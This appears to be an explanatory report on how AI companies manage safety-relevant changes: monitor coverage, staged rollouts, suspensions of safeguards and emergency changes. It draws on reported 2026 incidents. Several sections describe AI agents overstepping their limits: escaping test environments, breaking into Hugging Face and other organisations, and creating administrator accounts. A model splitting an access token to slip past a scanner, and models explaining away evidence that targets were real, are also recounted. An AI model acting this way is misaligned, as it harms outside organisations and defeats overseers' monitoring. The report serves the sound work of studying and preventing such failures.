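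OpenAI tested its new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them.

But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, already knowing what the agents had done, so the system should do well on that case. A replay also cannot show whether staff would have acted on the alert. The internet breach in September is better evidence because it was a new incident and OpenAI detected it during the training run. It is still only one case, and nobody can count the breaches a monitor missed without finding them some other way.

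### Where checks fail

Checks can fail because they don't cover everything that is running. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and some training runs in which models could use tools were not monitored. In August, it required monitoring for all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol could use tools. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports that models at the level of GPT-6 Luna were exempt from monitoring until OpenAI changed its rules in October. OpenAI also acknowledged in October that it had not properly enforced monitoring on jobs launched by its own agents.

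Each exemption from the checks may have seemed reasonable, given the cost. A company can find these gaps by comparing a list of everything running on its computers with a list of everything its checks have examined. OpenAI does something similar with Control Room and, according to The Insider, constantly looks for models running outside the system.

A check also offers little protection if the person whose change is being checked can edit it. If the limit of 100 misses is in a file that the engineer controls, she could raise it to 160 in the same change that loosens the threshold, and the software would report a pass. She could also delete difficult requests from the test set by arguing that they were mislabelled, and she might sometimes be right. The software should therefore use the version of the check from before her change, and someone outside the launch team should decide on changes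 to the limit and the test set.

OpenAI reasoned similarly when it decided where to put Control Room's stopping mechanism. Raj reports that the company considered the code for researchers' jobs unsuitable for critical protections because researchers own it and change it often. OpenAI put the mechanism in the software that runs the models, which is more uniform and has to be used by every job.

Settings can also drift after they pass a check. An engineer may change the live service directly, or forget to restore a setting after a repair. Software can catch this by regularly comparing the live settings with the approved ones. In the running example, a threshold that slipped to the looser value would let through ten more dangerous sessions a day. If the software compared settings monthly, about 300 of these sessions could get through before it found the error. An hourly comparison would usually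 find it before any did.

Finally, people can let flagged work continue, as Anthropic's reviewers did. The rule OpenAI introduced in August makes this harder for alerts that the system gives its highest rating. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the alert is false. In June, before the rule existed, on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

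The rating is therefore a weak point. Help Net Security reports that neither of the October cases received the highest rating, the only one that immediately pages OpenAI's security team, and that nothing stopped either run automatically. To find alerts that were rated too low, a company could have someone outside the project re-rate a sample of the lower-rated alerts each week, without seeing the original ratings or the project's launch date.

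## Staged rollout and rollback

A change can pass review and every automated check and still fail in live use, because a test system is smaller and more uniform than the real one. In a staged rollout, engineers limit the damage by giving the change to a few users or machines first. They often call this first group the *canary*, after the birds miners once used to detect gas. The procedure usually has six steps.

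1. *Choose a small first group.* It should resemble the rest of the users. Employees are easy to reach, but they rarely use a service the way the public does.
2. *Fix the measures and the stopping point in advance.* Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the rule at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other firms' websites. Every team that releases software must define what counts as failure, how the release will widen, and what to do if it fails. A team that picks the limit after seeing the results may pick one that the change passes.
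3. *Wait.* Some faults take days to appear. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, notes that a longer trial gives better data but slows releases.
4. *Compare the first group with an unchanged one over the same hours.* A comparison with last week could mistake a busy Monday for a fault.
5. *Widen in steps*, for example from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone, with the same comparison at each step.
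6. *Keep a tested way back.* Engineers should practise the rollback before they need it.

Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the evaluation has to be part of the release process. Otherwise a bad result may appear on a chart without stopping the release.

### Stopping a release automatically

By 2020, Microsoft had automated much of this procedure on Azure, its cloud platform. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which had been running for more than 18 months. Azure's engineers were starting more than 300 rollouts a day, so when machines began to fail, somebody had to work out which rollout, if any, was responsible.

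Gandalf first looked for types of fault that were much more common than the previous 30 days would predict. For each recent update, it then counted the faults that followed on the same machine, gave more weight to those that came soon after, and lowered the total if faults had also come before the update. It also checked what share of the faulty machines had received the update. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases determined whether the damage was wide enough to stop the rollout. A fast version of the analysis covered the hour before and after each update and took about five minutes, and a slower version covered 30 days and took about three hours.

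Li and colleagues report *precision*, the share of stopped rollouts that were really faulty, and *recall*, the share of faulty rollouts that the system stopped. For updates to the machines that run customers' programs, precision was 92.4%, so about one stop in 13 was a mistake. Recall was 100% only in the sense that no faulty rollout caused a high-impact outage, since smaller faults that the system missed don't count.

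For Azure's management services, the paper reports a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%. The recall looks too high. Over more than 1,200 deployments, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, a recall of about 95%. The published figure is close to the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which is much easier to keep high because most deployments had no faults.

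The paper describes an override that began when Gandalf blocked an update at an early stage because a different component had begun to fail. The team responsible for the update said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the block. Gandalf blocked the update again at the next stage for the same reason. This time the team investigated, found that its update was at fault, and had a fix in place by the time customers complained. The staged rollout gave the team a second chance to investigate, which it would not have had if the bypass had sent the update everywhere.

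In another case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update, so a team that waited only a day would have seen no crashes.

Gandalf also cut the time for a full deployment by more than half, partly because teams no longer had to clear suspicious alerts by email. People under a deadline have less reason to bypass a safeguard that speeds up their work. But developers could set the weight of any type of fault to zero, which made Gandalf ignore it. Li and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft, report that developers rarely did this. At an AI company, such a weight would be a safety-relevant setting, and changing it should require the same review as changing any other.

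Even good staging prevents only some failures. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### Why a short trial favours the looser threshold

Gandalf monitored crashes and errors, which computers record automatically. A classifier that misses a dangerous session produces no error, and dangerous sessions are so rare that a small trial may not include one that the classifier misses.

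Suppose each session has a probability *p* of being a dangerous one that the classifier misses. The chance that one session is *not* such a miss is 1 − p. If sessions are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* sessions is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the running example, the proposed threshold misses 15 dangerous sessions in 10 million, so *p* is 0.0000015. If the engineer tries it on 1% of traffic, the trial covers 100,000 sessions a day. The chance of at least one miss in a day is 1 − (1 − 0.0000015)^100,000, or about 14%, compared with about 5% under the current threshold. Wrong blocks in the same group would fall from about 2,000 a day to 500, a change that anyone could see within an hour.

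Setting the formula equal to 0.95 gives the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss. When *p* is small, that number is about 3/*p*, or 2 million sessions here.

| Share of traffic in the trial | Wrong blocks per day, current → proposed | Chance of a miss in one day, current | Chance of a miss in one day, proposed | Days for a 95% chance of a miss, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
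| 0.1% | 200 → 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 1% | 2,000 → 500 | 5% | 14% | 20 |
| 10% | 20,000 → 5,000 | 39% | 78% | 2 |

If the engineer spends her two days on a trial at 1%, there is a 74% chance that the classifier will miss no dangerous sessions. She could then truthfully report that wrong blocks fell by three quarters and that no harm occurred. Her manager would probably see this as a careful trial with an excellent result, although the new threshold misses three times as many dangerous sessions as the old one.

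Using a larger group would produce a result sooner, but with the same expected harm. Whatever the group's share of traffic, the service has to handle about 2 million sessions to have a 95% chance of missing at least one dangerous session, and on average it misses three in that many sessions.

Even one observed miss would be weak evidence that the new threshold is worse, because the current threshold would also produce at least one miss 63% of the time over 20 days at 1%. To tell the two thresholds apart, the team could run the trial for 80 days and reject the new threshold if it missed eight or more dangerous sessions. That rule would reject the proposed threshold about 91% of the time, and would wrongly reject one no worse than the current threshold about 5% of the time. These rates hold only if somebody recognises every miss, which is optimistic.

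The team can get better evidence without exposing anyone. It can measure the miss rate directly on a set of labelled requests. The software can also keep the current threshold in force while recording which sessions the proposed one *would* have released. In the running example, it would record about 150,000 sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer reading these would find about one dangerous session in 15,000, compared with one in 670,000 when reading random sessions under the new threshold. A slower, more accurate model could sort through the recorded sessions first.

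When a trial covers 1% of accounts, hostile users can raise their chance of being included by opening many accounts. Someone who opens 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one is in the trial group, and can then send every dangerous request from that account. The company could reduce this risk by randomly assigning sessions rather than accounts to the trial.

A live trial is still worth running because it can reveal some faults quickly. If the new setting crashes the classifier or slows every answer, a trial on 1% of traffic will show it in minutes.

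### Outages from changes that skipped the stages

The worst recent outages from routine changes involved visible faults of this kind. The companies missed them because they did not stage the change, or staged it too quickly while monitoring the wrong thing.

| Outage | The change | How far it went | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A detection file for security software | Windows computers with recent versions that received it in a 78-minute window | About 99% of sensors online ten days later |
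| OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | A service that collected data about computing clusters | All clusters within 29 minutes | More than four hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A data file for a classifier that detects bots | The whole network | About three hours for most traffic |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A switch that turned off a testing tool | The whole network within seconds; 28% of traffic failed | 25 minutes |

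CrowdStrike, a security company, released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. But it sent detection files to all customers at once to respond quickly to new attacks. The file sent on 19 July 2024 made the software try to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of earlier files among its reasons for trusting the new one, but neither those files nor the tests had used the 21st value.

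Sending the file to a first group of computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because a computer with the file crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine notification. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the company has since added stages for releasing these files, with a wait after each.

OpenAI monitored a rollout in December 2024 but tracked a measure that revealed the problem too late. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the company was installing a new monitoring service to make its systems more reliable. The service made every machine send demanding requests to the software that manages its cluster, and the load grew with cluster size. A test on a smaller cluster the day before had found nothing wrong. During the rollout, staff tracked the health of OpenAI's services, which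 kept working for a while because machines had stored the network addresses they needed. Those addresses expired over about 20 minutes, and by then the change had reached nearly every cluster.

The rollback also failed. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but removing the new service required the software it had overwhelmed. OpenAI promised phased rollouts for all such changes, emergency access for its engineers, and tests in which staff would deliberately release bad changes to see whether the systems detected and reversed them. The tests are the most useful of these measures because they show whether a rollback works before anyone depends on it.

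Cloudflare's first outage shows that a gradual change in one system can have an instant effect in another. Cloudflare was slowly updating permissions in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query on that database built the bot classifier's file, and Cloudflare's software sent it to the entire network. When the query ran on an updated part of the database, it returned duplicate entries, which made the file too large to load. The network failed and recovered as bad and good files alternated, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

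Time pressure is clearest in the December outage. Researchers had just disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and Cloudflare was hurrying to protect its customers (Cloudflare, 2025). It released the main protective change gradually, but staff then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They judged that the tool did not affect customers and turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This exposed an error that had been in the code for years.

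The staff followed the standard procedure. But this happened less than three weeks after the November outage, when Cloudflare was already reviewing the instant-update system because of that outage. A small side change during urgent work is easy to leave out of a staged rollout because it seems unimportant compared with the main task.

There are good reasons to send some changes quickly. If a company fixes a gap in a classifier but limits the fix to 1% of traffic for a week, the other 99% stays unprotected during that time. Even so, a ten-minute first stage would add little delay, and it would probably have been enough to stop the CrowdStrike file. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary. By May 2026, it had built Snapstone, a tool that releases settings gradually and reverses them automatically if the network's health declines.

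The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staging every setting makes little sense for smaller companies because it takes a lot of work and slows product development. That may be true, but a small AI company could stage only the settings that affect safety, which are far fewer.

### A limited release at OpenAI

Limited access worked much better for the long-running model that OpenAI paused and then restored in 2026. Only some staff were using it, under monitoring, when it began taking unwanted actions.

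In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's rules were to submit them on GitHub, where anyone could read them. The model was running in a sealed environment meant to keep it offline. Earlier models had given up at that barrier, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted its results on GitHub.

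In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so the full token never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI concluded that a monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a plan made of acceptable-looking steps. Its new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

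When the monitor pauses a session, the user may look at what happened and let the model continue. This is reasonable for false alarms, but the user also wants the job finished.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out, so its low rating seems to reflect the lucky outcome more than the action.

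OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account. By the detection formula, if a serious evasion happened once in 1,000 sessions and staff had run 500, they would still have about a 61% chance of seeing none. OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how reassuring the absence of serious evasions is.

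### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak was harmless, but it shows that limiting an agent to a few users doesn't limit what the agent can reach, so the first stage also needs tight limits on its access to outside systems.

A rollback prevents future harm but may not undo harm that has already happened. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it could not take back the advice that users had already followed. If a loosened safety threshold lets someone get instructions for a weapon, that person still has them after an engineer restores the old threshold.

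Deleted data causes a milder version of the problem. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated clean-up task that was meant to remove a few blocks of customers' internet addresses but began to remove all of them. Cloudflare was automating the task as part of its programme to make changes safer. The task removed the blocks one at a time, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. Many customers could then restore their own service with a switch. For about 300 blocks, the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers did not finish rebuilding those settings until late that evening. The company now plans to save snapshots of these settings so that it can restore them almost immediately.

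Before a staged rollout, a team should therefore ask what permanent harm the first stage could cause. In the running example, 20 days at 1% would let through about three dangerous sessions, two more than under the current threshold. If those sessions could involve help with biological weapons, the risk is too high, and the team should rely on labelled requests and the record-only comparison before any real user gets the looser setting.

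Early users also bear a risk for everyone else's benefit, often without knowing it. Cloudflare sends software changes first to its own employees and then to customers on free plans. This is understandable because a fault there interrupts the services the company considers least critical. Free customers get something in return, but a small charity's website may matter as much to its users as a bank's website does to the bank.

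A staged rollout exposes some people to a change first, but releasing to everyone at once would expose them too, along with everyone else. A company can make the rollout fairer by asking for volunteers, telling them what has changed, and rotating the first group. Employees are a poor choice for testing a classifier, though they are the obvious volunteers, because they will hardly ever send it a truly dangerous request. A trial on them would show fewer wrong blocks and almost no misses.

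User consent is also not enough when a change could harm other people. Someone who sends a dangerous request may be glad that the classifier missed it, and the possible victims are not part of the trial. For such changes, someone who is responsible for preventing those harms and is not on the launch team should set the stopping point and have the power to end the trial.

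## Temporary removal of safeguards and emergency changes

Staged rollouts suit changes that a company hopes to keep, but people also weaken safeguards for a few hours or days, meaning to restore them afterwards. For example, a technician disconnects a sensor to test it, or a tester removes an AI model's classifiers to find out what the model can do. Chemical plants, nuclear plants and airlines have long had rules for these removals. AI companies tightened theirs in 2026, after models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

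### How older industries suspend a safety function

In a chemical plant, an automatic system may close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A technician who wants to test the pressure sensor must first bypass it, or the test would shut down the plant. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, allows the plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Someone must authorise the bypass, and the operators must know how long it may last.

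Plants usually put these details on a written permit. The compensating measure might be an operator who watches a second gauge and can close the valve by hand. After the work, someone tests the automatic system before closing the permit, because a technician can easily reconnect a sensor wrongly or forget to reconnect it.

A US nuclear plant has diesel generators to keep the reactor cool if outside electricity fails. Its operating licence states how long the reactor may run with one of them out of service, called the *allowed outage time*. During that time, staff must confirm that the outside power lines work and that the other generator does not have the same fault.

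Airlines have a *minimum equipment list*, which the regulator approves. It sets out which items may be broken when an aircraft takes off, how many days they may stay broken, and what the crew or mechanics must do to compensate.

| | Bypass at a process plant | Generator outage at a US nuclear plant | Broken item on a US airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows it | A named person, by permit | The licence, within fixed limits | The approved list, though the captain may refuse to fly |
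| Substitute | For example, an operator at a second gauge | The other generator and the outside power lines | A changed procedure for the crew or mechanics |
| Time limit | Written on the permit | Often 72 hours | 3, 10 or 120 days for most items |
| When time runs out | A new approval or a shutdown | The reactor shuts down | The aircraft stays on the ground unless the airline has an extension |
| Proof of restoration | A test of the function | A test of the generator | A mechanic's signed record |

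A sensible time limit for a suspension depends on how much risk it adds per hour. If the company in the running example switched its classifier off, all 100 dangerous sessions a day would get through instead of 5, which is about four more per hour. A company willing to accept 12 additional dangerous sessions could leave the classifier off for about three hours. For the same added risk, it could use the looser threshold, which lets through ten more dangerous sessions a day than the normal one, for about 29 hours.

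The nuclear and airline limits also take much of the decision away from people in a hurry. Engineers and regulators decided months earlier, when no flight was waiting, which parts can be broken on an aircraft that is still safe to fly, so a mechanic with passengers at the gate does not have to work it out. They often allow one item to be broken only if a related one works, because it would be dangerous to treat every item separately, as Uber did with its braking and its operators.

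Permits fail when the people who need them do not see them. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. There was a permit for the work, but the day shift did not pass the information on. When another pump stopped, the night shift started this one without knowing that the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people.

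### What a suspension adds to the risk

Suppose a protection fails one time in 100 when it is switched on, and staff suspend it for 2% of the year, or about a week. If *p* is the protection's chance of failing, *s* the share of time it is suspended and *q* the substitute's chance of failing, then:

overall chance of failure = (1 − s) × p + s × q

With no substitute, *q* is 1, because nothing stops the hazard during the suspension.

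| Situation | Calculation | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2% suspension, no substitute | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 | 0.0298 |
| 2% suspension, substitute that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.0118 |
| No substitute, and staff forget to restore the protection for a further 30 days | 0.898 × 0.01 + 0.102 × 1 | 0.111 |

One week without a substitute triples the overall chance of failure, and two-thirds of the failures happen in that week. Making the main protection ten times more reliable would reduce the overall figure only from 0.0298 to 0.021. A fairly poor substitute would reduce it further and probably cost less. The last row shows why older industries require proof that the safeguard has been restored.

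The calculation assumes that danger is equally likely at any time. This is wrong for many AI evaluations, because testers remove a model's safeguards while they ask it to attack computers. If half of the model's dangerous actions happen during tests, *s* is 0.5, even if the tests take up only 2% of the year. The overall chance of failure is then 0.505 with no substitute and 0.055 with one that fails one time in ten. To get back to 0.01, the company needs a substitute as reliable as the safeguards it removed, or two that each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons.

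### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards such as a classifier that blocks hacking. The classifier would hide whether the underlying model can hack, and the company needs to know that before it decides how to protect the released version. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the only substitute for the missing safeguards was isolation from the internet, which was not in place.

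Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed. Claude attacked real organisations when its search led to them. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

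Anthropic had approved the removal, had a reason for it and believed it had a substitute, but it had no check that the substitute worked. It acknowledges that validating every path to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it does not attribute the problem to a deadline.

Nobody outside Anthropic raised the alarm either, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began looking for intrusions on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it had only preliminary signs of trouble. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems.

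Those numbers help explain why routine checks missed the six runs. Anthropic says in its August account that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company randomly sampled 10% of the runs, it would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and someone would still have to recognise it. Trying to connect from the test machine before the exercise would have revealed the open path without anyone reading a transcript.

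Even the special review missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious. The company disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. All four incidents happened in evaluations that the same partner had built.

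In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude's behaviour. But in its September assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

The assessment also shows that a substitute safeguard is weak if it depends on the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that block actions live reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because the monitor accepted the model's insistence that its surroundings were simulated.

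Sometimes testers cannot isolate the model. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. When an evaluation of an unreleased model requires internet access, Anthropic now intends to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays outside its task.

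METR agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications contained no report on the incidents, so the public account comes almost entirely from Anthropic. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

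Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should let METR learn more than most outside reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

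### Anthropic's new rules for testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Before the evaluation, the tester has the model try to escape the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment. If the model succeeds, it must stop and report how it escaped.

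Testers must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't find one may go outside the exercise to look for it. They should phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("you have no internet access"), because in these incidents a false description gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. During the run, a monitor that has been given the limits should end the exercise and alert a person if the model breaks them.

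A connection test done only at the start of a run can become outdated. The runs in the four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for an engineer to change a network setting halfway through. The software could repeat the test every few minutes and end the run if a connection succeeds.

Unlike an industrial permit, the published practices do not set a time limit or require proof that safeguards have been restored. In an evaluation, this proof would be confirmation that the tester can no longer use the model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic may cover this in its contracts, but a forgotten account would leave the tester with that access, much as a sensor that nobody reconnected would leave a machine unprotected.

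### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had also removed safeguards to measure what its models could do, and its test environment was meant to keep them off the open internet. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received several warnings that the isolation was failing. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
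| About 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
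| 5–6 July | Responders knew of specific weaknesses | They closed them and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not know that agents had reached the internet again and were breaking into Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence linking the agents to the attack | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

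When the responders decided on 27 June to let the run continue, they had correctly traced the activity to the evaluation and had seen what the agents were doing. OpenAI does not explain why they thought it could continue. Perhaps they expected a hacking test to look like an attack and took the alert as a sign that the test was working. Tests with the safeguards removed are generally difficult to monitor, because they are meant to produce activity that would be alarming anywhere else.

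A permit could have stated in advance that any activity beyond the test machines ends the run. The on-call staff would then have had a rule to look up, like the mechanic at the gate, instead of having to judge an unfamiliar risk on the spot.

Letting training continue in May possibly caused lasting harm. The agents that built a new message board in July came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI also found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Stopping a training run late can do more harm than stopping an evaluation late, because the model may already have learned the wrong behaviour.

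By 7 July, staff had closed every route to the internet they knew about, but agents found another within about a day. The company had shown that the known routes were closed but not that the environment was sealed. A simple connection test might have missed the remaining route, because it relied on a weakness nobody had known about. Having a supervised model try to escape before the restart, as Anthropic now asks of its testers, would have been more likely to find it, though that could also have failed.

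The people who approved the restart may also have lacked information that others had, as happened on Piper Alpha. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. For each evaluation without safeguards, a company could keep one log containing every earlier alert, and require anyone who wants to continue or restart the evaluation to read it.

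OpenAI does not say that a deadline influenced these decisions, although its executives had reportedly responded to earlier staff warnings about monitoring by citing the need to release models on time. Outside investigators cannot yet determine whether a deadline played a part. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the decisions in May and June is OpenAI's own. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

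It would also help to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had investigated that spring. If they had seen dozens of port scans and other odd behaviour from agents, all harmless, their advice in June would be easier to understand. That history would also suggest that other teams are likely to make the same decision.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity after a top-rated alert unless they can disprove the alert within 30 minutes. Staff who are unsure are therefore expected to pause, whereas in June the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it.

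Under this rule, the June responders could not have let the evaluation continue by calling the alert false, because they had confirmed the activity. But the rule might not have applied, because the alert came from a cybersecurity tool and OpenAI introduced the rule for monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. The company also has not said what severity its new system would have assigned to the alert.

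The rule will stop some harmless work. Suppose a company gets 40 severe alerts a month, of which 2 are genuine. Staff disprove 30 of the 38 false ones in time, so they pause work for the other 8 as well as the 2 genuine ones. If each pause lasts six hours, the company loses 60 hours a month, 48 of them to false alerts. A team close to a launch will notice those 48 hours, and the responders will feel pressure to accept weaker evidence that an alert is false.

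Better tools for investigating alerts would reduce the lost time without lowering the standard. For example, software could attach the agent's recent actions and network connections to each alert, so that responders do not spend 20 of their 30 minutes collecting this information.

Thirty minutes seems short enough for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which developed over days, although hundreds of agents were using one agent's technique within hours, according to METR's findings, quoted by Forlini. Thirty minutes is too long for harm that takes only a few minutes, such as deleting a database, so the company still needs safeguards that block such actions immediately.

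OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if the people paged do not respond within a short time. Without it, the activity could continue while everyone is asleep, even though the rule calls for a pause.

The rule also does not determine when work may restart, the decision that went wrong on 7 July. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. After the attack it was more cautious about restarting, keeping the evaluation that had led to the attack switched off and not automatically clearing lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to resume.

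### Emergency changes

Sometimes people have to change a safety-relevant setting before the usual reviewers can check the change. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and initially cut all outbound network access for the affected kind of research job. Waiting a day for peer review would have left the models with access to the company's systems.

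That change added protection, and its main drawback was that it interrupted research, which staff could resume later. A company can reasonably let one on-call person tighten a safeguard in an emergency, but loosening one should require a second person's approval, even at night, because the harm may be permanent. A hurried protective change can also cause damage, as it did in Cloudflare's December 2025 outage.

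Older industries also allow for emergencies that their rules do not cover. US nuclear regulations let staff depart from the plant's licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first. An airline captain in an emergency may break flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires, and the regulator can ask for a written report. Both rules make approval faster while keeping someone responsible for the decision.

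In the running example, suppose a faulty update makes the classifier block 40% of ordinary sessions, including those of people asking what to do after a child has swallowed bleach. This is an emergency because waiting would do harm. The on-call engineer should first try rolling back to a version that reviewers have already approved. If the old version will not load, she could ask a second on-call person to approve a looser threshold for 24 hours, with a slower model checking the sessions it lets through.

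The software should end the exception automatically. If the looser threshold lets through ten additional dangerous sessions a day, a 24-hour limit caps the total at ten, but the total reaches 900 if the engineer has to restore the setting manually and forgets for 90 days. Restoring a classifier that is still broken would restart the emergency, so the system should warn the staff a few hours before the limit and let someone other than the engineer extend it once. After the setting is restored, staff can run the labelled test requests to confirm that the normal protection works.

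The launch in two days, by contrast, leaves the engineer time for an ordinary review. Waiting does harm the 150,000 ordinary users a day whom the looser threshold would stop blocking, but the blocking has gone on for months, and the company did not treat it as an emergency until it threatened the launch.

### When the emergency route becomes the normal one

An emergency procedure is a temporary removal of a safeguard because it suspends part of the review, so the formula for suspensions applies. Suppose reviewers miss 2% of hazards in an ordinary review and 10% in the shortened version. If 5% of changes are emergencies, the company misses 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4% of hazards overall. If the share of emergencies grows to 40%, it misses 5.2%, even though neither procedure has become worse.

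The share of changes classed as emergencies can grow without anyone intending it to. If ordinary approval takes a day and emergency approval takes 20 minutes, an engineer with a deadline saves most of a day by calling her change urgent. The later review rarely discourages her, because by then the change has been live for a week without visible problems, and a reviewer who objects has to ask for its removal from a working product.

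The reviewer should therefore judge separately whether the change was right and whether it could have waited, since a good change may not have been urgent. If the reviewer asks only about the result, people will treat every successful shortcut as a reason to take the next one, much as each safe shuttle flight made the damaged seals seem more acceptable.

A rise in emergency changes may also mean the ordinary procedure is too slow. If staff repeatedly need urgent permission for the same kind of change, the company can assess it once, without time pressure, and approve it in advance with fixed limits, as airlines do with their equipment lists. Punishing staff for these requests would probably lead them to make the changes without telling anyone.

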